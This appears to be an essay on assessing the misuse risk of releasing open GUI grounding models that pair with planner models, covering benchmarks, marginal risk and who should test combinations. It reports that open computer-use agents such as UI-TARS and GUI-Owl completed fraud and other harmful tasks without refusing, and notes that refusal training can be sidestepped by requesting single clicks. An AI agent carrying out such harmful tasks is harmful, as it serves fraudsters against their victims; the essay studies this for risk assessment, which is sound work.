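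The control program accounts for part of this. Li, Paik and Sui also ran four existing agents, including GTA1 and Agent S3, with Qwen3.5-9B. Those agents averaged 35.2% within 100 steps, compared with 60.9% in published results with GPT-5. With the same Qwen planner, the new program scored about 12 points above the four agents' average.

GTA1-7B's contribution is much less clear. With Qwen3.5-9B, about 73% of the agent's actions used the graphical interface, and most of the rest were typed commands or direct calls to software. The grounding model is optional in this design for planners that can click accurately, and Li, Paik and Sui don't report an ablation that removes it. The results therefore show that a capable agent can run without any provider, but leave open whether it needed GTA1.

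OSWorld consists of ordinary tasks, and skill at these may not carry over to every kind of harm. In a stricter test by Sun and colleagues, where each action had to match a recorded route, agents did worst on tasks such as fake orders and mass reporting, which involve complicated menus. They did best on fraud. GUI-Owl completed 68% of the fraud tasks, because many of them use the same steps as sending a normal message. A local agent that is good at office work is therefore probably good at fraud too.

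### When the released model can plan

With a native agent, the user doesn't need to supply a planner. The agent receives the whole task and could refuse it, so the third premise doesn't apply. However, the open native agents that researchers have tested rarely refuse harmful tasks.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B refused none of Sun and colleagues' 1,381 instructions. In the stricter test with recorded routes, it completed 33.3% of 144 tasks. That probably understates its ability, since Seed-2.0-Pro scored 27.1% on the same test but 78% on the phone. UI-TARS took an average of 44 seconds per task, compared with 78 seconds for a person doing the 50 phone tasks by hand.

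Refusal training can build on more existing ability here than in a grounding model. Sun and colleagues found that GUI-Owl-1.5-8B identified 68.8% of harmful instructions when asked whether they were harmful, but refused none when given the same kind of instructions as tasks. The parts of the network associated with safety were much less active when the model was acting as an agent, and artificially strengthening them restored some refusals. A developer could try to build this strengthening into the model before release.

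However, users could undo the refusal training in an open model, or avoid triggering it by asking for only one click at a time. A version of UI-TARS that refused to send a fraudulent email would still have no reason to refuse a request for "the Send button" from another planner. Refusal training in a native agent therefore protects against misuse of the model as released, but does little when the model is used only for grounding in a composite agent.

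GTA1-7B may also have kept some ability to plan. Its developer could give it harmful tasks directly and count how many it refuses and how many it completes. This test would be a useful part of a separate assessment, but would only cover the model acting alone.

### Safeguards where the intent is visible

Defenders of separate assessment can reply that safeguards belong where someone's intentions are visible. Training a grounding model to refuse would inconvenience honest users and stop almost nobody with harmful intentions, so safeguards are better placed in planners and in the banks, email services and shops where the harm takes place. Evidence from CoAct-1 supports this, since safety training had more effect in the planner than in the operator. A developer who releases a grounding model without refusal training therefore omits no effective safeguard.

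A planner could refuse harmful tasks, but the one a user chooses may not. Suppose two planners attempt 1,000 harmful tasks with the same grounding model, and each completes 60% of the tasks it doesn't refuse. If one planner refuses 76% of the tasks, as GPT-5.4-medium did on the phone, it completes 144. If the other never refuses, it completes 600. A developer who tests only the grounding model can't know which figure is closer to the truth.

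The average planner isn't a good guide either, because people who intend harm can look for one that doesn't refuse. When such planners were poor at operating computers, a developer could reasonably assume that serious misuse would require a hosted model and a way past its provider's safeguards. That assumption is hard to maintain now that a planner running on a single workstation can complete over 70% of OSWorld tasks. The third premise, that refusal belongs mainly in the planner, is correct, but it makes the risk of releasing a grounding model depend on which planners people can run without a provider.

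## What one more released grounding model adds

People can already run planners that never refuse, so a new grounding model adds to the risk of misuse only if it lets someone do more than existing tools allow. According to the fourth premise, it hardly does, because good grounding models are already available. Existing tools now include much more than earlier grounding models, which strengthens the premise for some users and makes it irrelevant for others.

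### Marginal risk as a calculation

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for instance, but anyone can find the same information on the Internet. The assessor first names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. After that, the assessor looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

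In their two worked examples, they judge the marginal risk low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers have long had automated tools and defenders can use the new models too. They judge it considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Photoshop could already produce such images, but a model tuned to a particular person makes them much easier for unskilled people to produce. So a new model can add risk even when an older tool could in principle do the same job.

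For a grounding model, the first quantity to estimate is the added capability. Take one user with a given budget and one task $t$. Let $A$ be the set of agents this user could build or hire without the new model, $A_G$ the set they could build with it, and $s(a,t)$ the success rate of agent $a$ on the task. The added capability is

$$\Delta = \max_{a \,\in\, A \cup A_G} s(a,t) \;-\; \max_{a \,\in\, A} s(a,t)$$

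$\Delta$ can't be negative, because the user can always ignore the new model, and it is zero if the user already has something at least as good. The risk from a release also depends on how many such users intend harm, how much damage each success does, and how well banks, email services and other targets defend themselves.

The difference in success rate should be reported in percentage points rather than as a relative increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a grounding model that doubles a success rate from 1% to 2% adds less than one that raises it from 50% to 60%.

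Almost all the disagreement is about what belongs in $A$.

### Compared with earlier grounding models

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the OSWorld team's official results workbook as of 7 August 2026, lists OpenAI's o3 at 23.0% within 100 steps when it does its own clicking. It reaches 51.0% with Jedi-7B and 53.1% with GTA1.

Jedi's release therefore added 28 points for someone limited to o3. GTA1 added 30 points for anyone who didn't know about Jedi, but only 2.1 for anyone who did. Those 2.1 points are within the noise of a benchmark this size, and may come from GTA1's method of choosing among eight proposals. If GTA1 had come out first, Jedi would have added nothing, so the small gain depends on release order and is a poor measure of how useful the second model is.

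The older models in the baseline may also be better than their published scores. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that an assessor should judge an open model by what a well-resourced user could achieve with it after further training. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which releases open models. If assessors judge a new model this way, they should judge the older ones the same way. GUI-Spotlight's developers raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B to 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro by training it on a small dataset, so a new model that scored 52% would offer little to anyone able to repeat that training.

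Most people can't modify a model themselves. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who use models unmodified, from skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like those of the model's developer. But they note that a skilled team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. The baseline for an unskilled user therefore includes whatever more skilled people have already shared.

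The premise is weakest for software that earlier models handle badly. When ScreenSpot-Pro came out, the best model hit only 4% of the icons without text. The first open model to hit most of them would give users of engineering software a capability that no earlier release had provided, even if it did not raise OSWorld scores.

### Compared with planners that click for themselves

GPT-4o needed Jedi because it clicked so badly. Many recent general models don't have that problem. These are some of the results in Yutori's copy, all with a limit of 100 steps:

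| Agent | Type | Date of result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Framework that can also run code | July 2026 | 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model alone | August 2026 | 86.0% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Framework that can also run code | May 2026 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General model alone | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Specialised model alone | April 2026 | 80.4% |
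| GTA1 with GPT-5 | Framework that can also run code | October 2025 | 63.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General model alone | October 2025 | 62.9% |

In October 2025, GTA1 with GPT-5 scored half a point higher than the best Claude model working alone. Ten months later, Claude Fable 5 scored more than 22 points higher than GTA1 with GPT-5, and it did so without a separate grounding model, an accessibility tree or code.

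The leaderboard has no entry that pairs Claude Fable 5 with a better grounding model, so a gain is still possible, but there isn't much room for one. Claude Fable 5 failed 14% of the tasks, and Epoch AI had judged about 10% of OSWorld's tasks to be seriously flawed. Some of the remaining failures must come from planning.

It is harder to tell whether the leading frameworks still use an open grounding model. The leaderboard has no column for grounding models, and the names of the top entries give at most the planner, as in "Pointer Agent w/ Opus 4.7". The entries that name a grounding model, such as Jedi-7B or GTA1, date from 2025. UiPath's Screen Agent, which in its published form uses UI-TARS-1.5 for grounding, reached 67.1% with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, so open grounding models were still part of competitive agents then. The six highest-ranked frameworks can also run code, so it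 is hard to attribute their scores to clicking.

A hosted model belongs in the baseline for misuse only if it will do the harmful task, and some, such as GPT-5.4-medium, refuse many harmful tasks. A new grounding model that adds nothing for an honest subscriber to such a model might therefore help a fraudster with the same subscription a good deal, unless the fraudster already has another agent that doesn't refuse.

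### Compared with open native agents

Open native agents, which rarely refuse, are such an alternative, and they are the best evidence for the fourth premise.

Small open models that work without a separate planner have improved quickly. Yutori's copy lists UI-TARS-1.5-7B at 27.3% in July 2025 and EvoCUA-8B, an open model of about the same size, at 46.1% in January 2026, both within 50 steps. The local composite agent built by Li, Paik and Sui scored 44.5% within the same limit, with Qwen3.5-9B as the planner and GTA1-7B as the default grounding model. Someone with a modest graphics card can therefore get about the same result from one 8B model as from two models of similar size joined by a carefully designed program. A new grounding model would help this user only if it noticeably improved the pair.

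The comparison is less clear with better hardware. The same composite agent reached 72.3% with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner, far above EvoCUA-8B, but H Company's Holo3-35B-A3B scored 80.4% over two runs. The leaderboard doesn't list which models have open weights. H Company published the weights of its Holo1.5 models, and if people can download this version of Holo3 too, they have a better local agent than any GTA1 composite tested so far.

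Counting native agents in the baseline complicates separate assessment, because a native agent can also serve as the grounding model in another developer's agent, as UI-TARS does in Agent S2. If native agents keep improving, specialised grounding models will add less and less, but the developer of a native agent will have to consider both what it does alone and what it does in someone else's composite agent.

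### Compared with agents that use code

Many tasks don't require accurate clicking. A screenshot of a spreadsheet may show a total of 1,240 but not whether someone typed the number or a formula produced it. Two lines of Python can read the formula from the file, and a third can change it.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built around this idea at Salesforce, the company behind GTA1. Its main model runs commands and Python scripts to read and edit *program state* (the files, databases and page structure that hold a task's data), and has no mouse control. A separate web helper clicks on page elements by their names in the page's code, so it doesn't need coordinates either. The main model uses a GUI helper that works from screenshots only for things it can't reach through code, such as a shape on a drawing canvas or a pop-up that scripts can't close. When the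 agent judges the task finished, a further check inspects the saved result.

Yang and colleagues tested it on the 108 long tasks of OSWorld 2.0, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the model throughout:

| How Claude Opus 4.8 controls the computer | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Typed commands only | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct (code, with helpers for the screen) | 26.9% | 61.6% |

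Code alone did worse than screenshots, and the combination did best. The gap of almost 16 points in partial score between the last two rows reflects more than the value of clicking, because the run with typed commands also had no helpers of any kind and no final check. Removing just the final check from StateAct lowers the score by about four points.

StateAct used its GUI helper on only 28 of the 108 tasks, and in 1.1% of the main model's steps. To test whether the helper needed to be a strong model, Yang and colleagues replaced Claude in that role with SFR-CUA, their own 31-billion-parameter model. On OSWorld-Verified, the average partial score fell only from 81.9% to 81.1%, even though SFR-CUA on its own scores 14 points lower than Claude there. On OSWorld 2.0, the score fell from 61.6% to 43.2%.

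With the same planner, a better screen model thus raised the score by less than one point on short tasks and by 18 points on long ones. The helper also decides its own steps within each part of the job, so some of the 18 points must come from planning. The experiment still shows that a component used in about one step in a hundred can have a large effect on the result, so an assessor can't dismiss a grounding model just because agents seldom click.

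$\Delta$ is zero for any task that a script can finish, such as renaming files or filling in a spreadsheet, however good the new grounding model is. If a program can be controlled only through its screen, the baseline should not include agents that use code.

### Who gains

Suppose a developer is about to release a grounding model that is slightly better than its predecessors on ordinary screens and much better on crowded engineering software. The first row below uses Claude Fable 5's score, and the first figure in the second row is GTA1's score with o3. The other numbers are invented.

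| User and task | Best without the new model | Best with it | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a frontier native agent, office work | 86% | 86% | 0 |
| Someone limited to o3, office work | 53% | 56% | 3 |
| Someone limited to a planner that can't click, engineering software | 10% | 45% | 35 |

The customer in the first row gains nothing because the new model only improves agents they have no reason to use. In the second row, older grounding models already provide most of the benefit. The last user's planner can produce the right steps, but no available grounding model can reliably click the targets.

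An average over these users would obscure a large gain for a few of them. If 95 users in 100 gain nothing and five gain 35 points, the average gain is less than two points. People who intend harm have a reason to avoid hosted models, so they may be more common among the five than among the 95.

### Cost and running locally

A success rate doesn't account for the cost of each attempt. Yang and colleagues put StateAct's cost at about $7.80 per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with about $72 for the same Claude model working from screenshots. A budget of $720 therefore covers ten attempts with screenshots, of which about two succeed, or 92 attempts with StateAct, of which about 25 succeed. StateAct completes about twelve times as many tasks for the same money, although its success rate is less than a third higher.

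That saving comes from the way StateAct controls the computer, not from a cheaper grounding model, but replacing an expensive grounding model with a small one could produce a similar saving. For harms that depend on volume, such as fake reviews or mass reporting, $s$ in the formula should therefore be the number of tasks a user can complete on a given budget. A new model that was no more accurate than GTA1 but ran on a cheap laptop would then have a positive $\Delta$ for some users, although no benchmark would show an improvement.

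Running models locally can also protect privacy, which benchmarks don't measure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that it lets hospitals and banks use a model without sending confidential data to its developer. A local grounding model doesn't provide this privacy if the planner is hosted, so it matters only when it lets a user run the whole agent on their own machine. Several downloadable grounding models already run locally, so another one adds this benefit only for users whose machines or software the others don't suit.

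### Small steps that add up

The main objection to the fourth premise is that developers can do all these calculations correctly and still overlook how small gains add up across releases. Suppose the best local agent succeeds at some harmful task 20% of the time, and nine grounding models released one after another each raise that rate by four percentage points. Each developer compares its model with the previous one and correctly reports a small gain, but together the nine releases raise the success rate to 56%.

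The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that fails to notice water slowly heating. It proposes setting a tolerable level of risk first and comparing every release with that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern about open-weight models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

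*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if each release is compared only with the latest models, total risk can rise without anyone detecting it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) adds that people may come to accept levels of risk they would once have found intolerable. These arguments concern how risk adds up, and neither paper measures a rise in harm from grounding models. But the o3 results depend on the baseline in the same way, since GTA1 adds 30 points over o3 alone and only two over o3 with Jedi.

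The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal risk assessment as an excuse for building dangerous systems. It compares a developer to a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The existence of other careless laboratories clearly wouldn't excuse this one, but a marginal risk assessment wouldn't excuse it either, because each laboratory adds almost a full percentage point to the total risk.

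Grounding models are a harder case because one can substitute for another, and a fraudster needs only one that works. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* illustrates this overlap with three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is 99.2%, and removing any one developer lowers it only to 96%. Each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of about three percentage points, but the three reports add up to less than 10 points of the 99.2% total.

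A developer can reply that it controls only what its own release adds. If Salesforce had kept GTA1 to itself, people with o3 could still have paired it with Jedi, and the score would have been about two points lower. Some frontier companies apply similar reasoning in their policies, which, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, let a company weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

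The reply is sound for a single decision about a model that others can easily replace. It works less well for a developer that releases a series of models, as H Company is responsible for every step from Holo1.5 to Holo3. It also doesn't account for other people building the next step on a released model. GTA1-7B started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so part of what GTA1 added was possible only because ByteDance had published those weights. The reply becomes dangerous if developers start counting models that competitors haven't released yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

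A single developer can't stop the series of releases, but it could make the cumulative progress visible by publishing two figures for each release, the gain over the best current alternative and the gain over a fixed reference such as the agents of early 2024. The first figure helps in judging whether holding the model back would change much. The second would show how far the whole series had come, which developers need to know for the periodic review of cumulative capability that Tse and colleagues recommend.

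## Better planners after the release

Both figures would apply to the day of the release. A success rate can change after that, because it depends on the planner as well as the grounding model, and anyone can replace the planner. The fifth premise, that an assessment which is right at release stays right because published weights don't change, does hold for a test on a fixed set of screenshots. If GTA1-7B hits 67.7% of OSWorld-G's reworded targets today, it will hit about the same share next year.

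Let $\mathcal{P}_t$ be the planners that people can use at time $t$, and $S(P,G)$ the success rate of planner $P$ with grounding model $G$, as before. The best that anyone can do with $G$ is then

$$C_t = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t} S(P, G)$$

The grounding model $G$ is fixed, but the set of available planners $\mathcal{P}_t$ keeps growing. Companies sometimes retire hosted planners, but nobody can recall a planner with open weights, so $C_t$ can only rise for people who run their own models. A measurement on release day gives a lower bound on what $G$ will later help to do.

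### Agent S3 with different planners

In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested Simular's Agent S3 on 361 OSWorld tasks with several planners and a 100-step limit. They call the benchmark OSWorld, but the scores they list for Jedi and GTA1 match those from OSWorld-Verified.

| Planner | One run per task | Ten runs, with a judge picking one |
|---|---|---|
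| GPT-5 Mini | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| o3 | 61.1% | not listed |
| GPT-5 | 62.6% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, five runs each | not listed | 72.6% |

The paper doesn't name the grounding model behind these scores. On its page for the downloadable package, Simular recommends UI-TARS-1.5-7B with GPT-5 as the planner. For the previous version, Agent S2.5, it recommended the same grounding model with o3. UI-TARS-1.5-7B is therefore the likely choice in every row, but these recommendations are for users, and the researchers may have run a different model.

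A release-day assessment can become outdated within months. Simular released Agent S2.5 in August 2025 and Agent S3 in October, and between the two releases it changed the planner it recommended but kept the same grounding model.

If the grounding model was the same throughout, replacing GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5 added 12.8 points. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added 1.5, too little to distinguish from chance on 361 tasks.

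### Gains that don't come from the planner

The rise from 62.6% to 72.6% comes mostly from extra attempts. The agent tries each task ten times from the same starting state. For every action, a model compares the before and after screenshots, with a close-up of where the agent clicked, and writes down what changed. A judge then reads the accounts of all ten runs and picks one run. With GPT-5 as the only planner, this method adds 7.3 points.

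At about $0.72 per run, ten runs cost at least $7.20 per task, and they require a computer the user can reset, such as a virtual machine. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that parallel runs can interfere if they share an email account or a shopping cart. This gain may not carry over to harms that involve other people, because a fraudster can't have ten agents email the same victim and then keep only the best attempt.

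The paper also compares Agent S3 with its predecessor, using GPT-5 in both, which makes it possible to put the different kinds of gain next to each other:

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace GPT-5 Mini with GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 49.8% | 62.6% | 12.8 |
| Remove the Manager from Agent S2 | 48.8% | 57.9% | 9.1 |
| Then add an agent that writes code | 57.9% | 62.6% | 4.7 |
| Run Agent S3 ten times and let a judge pick | 62.6% | 69.9% | 7.3 |
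| Give half of those runs to Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9% | 72.6% | 2.7 |

The two changes to Agent S2's design add 13.8 points without any new model, slightly more than switching from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5. The Manager's constant replanning seemed to help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the planner, but GPT-5 did much better without a Manager. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explain that current models can keep track of a short plan by themselves, and that a separate list of subgoals can become outdated. Someone who had tested GPT-5 with the right grounding model, but only in the old design, would have underestimated the combination by nine points.

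Such gains also vary by benchmark. Yang and colleagues report that StateAct raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 80.9% to 81.9% on OSWorld-Verified, but from 69.0% to 81.9% on AndroidWorld.

UiPath's agent has no code tools, so its results depend more on how well it uses the screen. It pairs UI-TARS 1.5 with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash, and UiPath reports a score of 53.6% on OSWorld within 50 steps. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, attributes that score to the version with GPT-5.

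UiPath also has a method for improving the clicks without retraining UI-TARS. In about 11% of cases, the point that UI-TARS returned lay outside every button, field or menu that UiPath's own software had detected. The program then crops a 512 by 512 pixel square around that point and runs UI-TARS again on the crop. The second answer always differed from the first, but it wasn't necessarily correct. If the method works, even the accuracy per click can rise after release with the weights unchanged.

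UiPath (2026) announced in a press release that the agent, now with Claude Opus 4.5, had taken first place on OSWorld-Verified. It scored 67.1%, which was 13.5 points higher than with GPT-5. The new planner may not account for the whole gain, because UiPath may also have improved other parts of the agent.

### One grounding model under eight planners

*MacAgentBench* is better evidence because it reports its grounding model. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built its 676 tasks in 25 macOS applications. They ran Agent S3 with eight planners, always with UI-TARS-1.5-7B for grounding, a limit of 50 steps and no judge. They also ran each planner alone, with only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard.

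| Planner | Alone | In Agent S3 with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 4.7% | 9.6% | 4.9 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 7.1 |
| Qwen3VL-8B | 14.5% | 28.6% | 14.1 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 16.1 |
| Qwen3VL-235B-A22B | 21.6% | 46.7% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 27.7 |

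Agents using the same UI-TARS-1.5-7B weights completed 9.6% of the tasks with InternVL3.5-8B as the planner and 66.9% with Claude Opus 4.6. Working alone as a native agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 9.8%. A developer who had tested it alone or with InternVL3.5-8B would have seen little to worry about. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, ten months after UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so no test on release day could have included it.

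However, the last column doesn't measure what UI-TARS contributed. Agent S3 can also run code and AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac applications, and 148 of the tasks use the command line. In Simular's sample code, the main model writes both the plan and the code, so changing the planner usually changes the model that writes the code too. The scores for planners working alone may also be too low, because Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini all worked from one general prompt and had to write their own mouse commands, which may not be how each clicks best.

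Fu and colleagues did not isolate the contribution of UI-TARS, which would have required another set of runs in which the planner kept the code tools but did its own clicking. *MacAgentBench* refutes the idea that one success rate can permanently describe a grounding model, but it does not show how much of the rise depended on UI-TARS.

### Testing with the strongest planner available

A developer can't test a new grounding model with planners that don't exist yet, but it can avoid testing with a weak one. The simplest approach is to run the model with the strongest planners available, in the best published agent design, with several attempts per task.

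The model that performs best alone may not be the best planner to pair with a grounding model. In *MacAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 was by far the best model working alone, but pairing it with a grounding model raised its success rate by only half a point, to 58.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 was much weaker alone, yet it reached a higher success rate when paired and gained more than any other planner tested. Developers should therefore try several planners, including some that plan well but click badly.

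Even a thorough test of this kind covers only the present and leaves out combinations that nobody has tried yet, such as the same planner in a better agent design.

### Letting a person do the planning

Another approach is to replace the planner with a person who knows the software well. The person decides on each step from the task and the screen. They can type and use keyboard shortcuts but can't use the mouse, so to click something they describe it in words and the grounding model chooses the point. The result estimates the highest success rate the grounding model would allow if planning were no longer the problem.

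In this example with invented numbers, a developer tests 100 tasks in engineering software. A skilled person using the mouse completes 90 of them.

| Who plans | With the older grounding model | With the new one | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's best planner | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| The skilled person | 24 | 60 | 36 |

The new grounding model lets the agent complete 12 more tasks with today's planner and 36 more with a person planning. A future planner as good as the person could raise the number of tasks the agent completes from 20 to 60 without any change to the published weights. The agent would still fail the remaining 30 tasks, which the person could complete with a mouse but not through the grounding model, until someone improved the grounding.

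The example follows the success formula, in which better planning multiplies the value of accurate clicks. With the test, the developer doesn't have to trust the formula, because the result includes the person's retries and detours.

The person in the test can't give coordinates or say "40 pixels below the logo", because the test would then measure the person's eyesight. Nobody should attempt the same task twice, since they would remember the solution, so the developer needs a separate group of people for each grounding model and another for the mouse. At ten minutes per attempt, the 300 attempts by people would take 50 hours, which most organisations that can train such a model could manage.

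The estimate isn't a true "ceiling", though, because a person isn't an upper limit on planning. People completed about 72% of OSWorld tasks in the benchmark's own comparison, while Yutori's copy of the leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0%. A future planner could also learn which descriptions a particular grounding model handles best, write code where a person would click, or make ten attempts without getting tired. The estimate is more useful for comparing two grounding models than for setting a limit on either.

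### Extrapolating and adding a margin

The third approach is to measure how quickly success rates have risen and assume that they will keep rising. Let $S_0$ be today's success rate on a set of harmful tasks, $g$ the expected rise per year, $T$ the number of years the assessment has to cover, $m$ a margin for error and $L$ the highest rate the developer would tolerate. The developer can then release the model if

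$$S_0 + gT + m \le L$$

Suppose the rate is 30% today, the expected rise is 10 points a year, the margin is 10 points and the limit is 60%. A company that hosts its model and reviews it every year has to cover only one year, so its result is 50%, which is acceptable. If the weights are public and people will use them for three years, the result is 70%, which is over the limit. Only $T$ differs between the two cases, because the company can withdraw its hosted model at the next review, while a developer that releases the weights has to cover the whole period in which people will find the model useful.

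$g$ is hard to choose because the available examples imply very different rates. If Agent S3 used the same grounding model with o3 and GPT-5, its 1.5-point gain over the four months between their releases implies a rise of less than 5 points a year. With Jedi-7B, replacing GPT-4o with o3, released eleven months later, added at least 16 points, or about 17 points a year. Over three years, the two rates differ by more than 35 points, so the choice of example would decide the outcome.

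A straight line also can't continue past 100%, and it misses sudden changes, such as a planner that learns to write code for tasks it used to fail by clicking. A wide margin covers some of this, but there is no good way to set its width. Extrapolation also predicts what the whole agent will do, so the developer still has to find out how much of that the agent would do with an older grounding model.

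### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI set a precedent for testing what other people might add to an open model. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model further on biology tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing, and on hacking exercises in a programming environment.

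The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The developer of a grounding model could copy part of this method by training its own model to carry out whole tasks, since other people may do the same, and measuring how capable the result is. This would be a fairer test of a model like GTA1-7B than prompting it once with a harmful task.

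But gpt-oss could plan, and OpenAI controlled the weights that it expected others to misuse. The most important addition to a grounding model is a planner, which will usually come from another company and may not exist yet. The results would also be harder to interpret. If a grounding model paired with Claude Opus 4.6 completes many harmful tasks, most of the ability may come from Claude. The developer would have to repeat the test with an older grounding model, and with Claude choosing where to click without a grounding model, before attributing any of the ability to the new release.

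OpenAI's conclusion is also specific to mid-2025. The study used the training methods and comparison models of that time, and people can still retrain gpt-oss with methods developed since.

### When planners stop needing the old model

A defender of the fifth premise can argue that an old grounding model matters less over time. GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing from Agent S3 and UI-TARS together, even with code tools included. Claude Fable 5 got its 86.0% without a separate grounding model. If separate grounding models come to add little to any planner, a release-day assessment will overstate the later risk, which is safer than understating it.

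This is probably right in the long run, and $C_t$ can still rise. The best agent that includes UI-TARS can get better every year while $\Delta$, the capability that UI-TARS adds, shrinks to zero.

However, $\Delta$ may rise before it falls, because a planner gains most from a grounding model when it plans well but clicks badly. The differences in *MacAgentBench* roughly follow this pattern, growing from about 5 points with InternVL3.5-8B to more than 25 with Claude Opus 4.6, then almost disappearing with GPT-5.4. The code tools account for part of these differences, so the evidence is only suggestive.

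The timing also differs between users. Of the open-weight planners, the largest, Qwen3VL-235B-A22B, gained the most. People who want to avoid a provider's safeguards depend on open-weight planners, so an old grounding model could still be growing more important to them after it has become useless to subscribers to the best hosted model.

### When to assess again

A developer can't rerun every test whenever someone releases a language model. It would be more practical to decide in advance which events matter:

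| Observation | What to check |
|---|---|
| A much better planner with open weights appears, or a hosted one that rarely refuses | Success on a fixed set of tasks, with this grounding model, with an older one, and with the planner clicking for itself |
| Someone publishes a better agent design or a way to correct clicks | The same tasks with the new software and the old models |
| Someone retrains the grounding model to carry out whole tasks | What the new version completes and refuses alone |
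| An agent with this grounding model completes a kind of task that none could before | Whether harmful tasks in the same software are now possible |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack, or people report misuse | Whether the published weights are vulnerable, or were needed for the misuse |

The fixed set of tasks has to be large enough to reveal a change. With success rates near 50% and independent results, 100 tasks would reliably reveal only a rise of about 14 percentage points or more, while 361 tasks would reveal a rise of about 7. The same checks can show that the grounding model no longer matters, for instance if every planner tested does as well by choosing where to click itself. The developer could then focus on newer models.

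How much a new assessment can help depends on who is at risk. If the model clicks Delete instead of Archive, the developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, and honest users have good reason to switch. Simular and other makers of agent software can also change the grounding model they recommend. Fraud victims gain less from these measures, because a fraudster whose agent works has no reason to update it.

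To limit misuse, the developer can ask services that host the model to stop offering it or to watch for abuse. This would affect people who use a hosted copy, which Simular recommends for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but not people who run their own. The developer can also tell banks, email companies and the providers of hosted planners which tasks have become easier, so that they can adapt their defences. Finally, it can keep its next grounding model on its own servers. The old agents would still work, but the new model wouldn't help them click more accurately.

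## Who is expected to assess the combination

Someone has to test pairs of models, and retest them when planners improve. That could be the developer that releases the grounding model, the company behind the planner, whoever combines the two, or a public body. European law assigns some of this work to the makers of the largest planners and to companies that build high-risk systems, and almost none to the developer of a small open grounding model.

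### Three grades of foreseeability

A common limit on a producer's responsibility is *foreseeability*, which means the producer answers for uses it could have expected but not for every use that turns out to be possible. The developer of a grounding model can fairly be expected to consider the combinations it advertises, probably those in common use, and perhaps those that are merely possible.

GTA1 is a useful test case because its developers named the planners, o3 and GPT-5. Savarese and colleagues also criticise earlier research for rarely testing a grounding model together with a planner, "a critical aspect that existing studies largely overlook". Anyone who reads the paper learns which planner to attach and roughly what success rate to expect, so these pairs were clearly foreseeable. The developers had already built the agent needed for a misuse test and lacked only a set of harmful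 tasks.

It is harder to judge on release day which planners will commonly be used with a model. GTA1's developers couldn't have known which planners Cua would pair with their model, but they could have seen that people mostly used earlier grounding models with GPT-4o or a Claude model. Testing GTA1 with one leading hosted planner and one good open planner would have covered most of the combinations people later used.

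GTA1-7B with Qwen3.8-27B, the pair used in Li, Paik and Sui's most successful local agent, is the difficult case because the planner appeared well after GTA1. Nobody could have named the pair in mid-2025, so a duty to test it would have been impossible to meet. But it was quite predictable that better open planners would come, so a duty to plan for something like this pair, using the forward-looking tests described earlier, could have been met.

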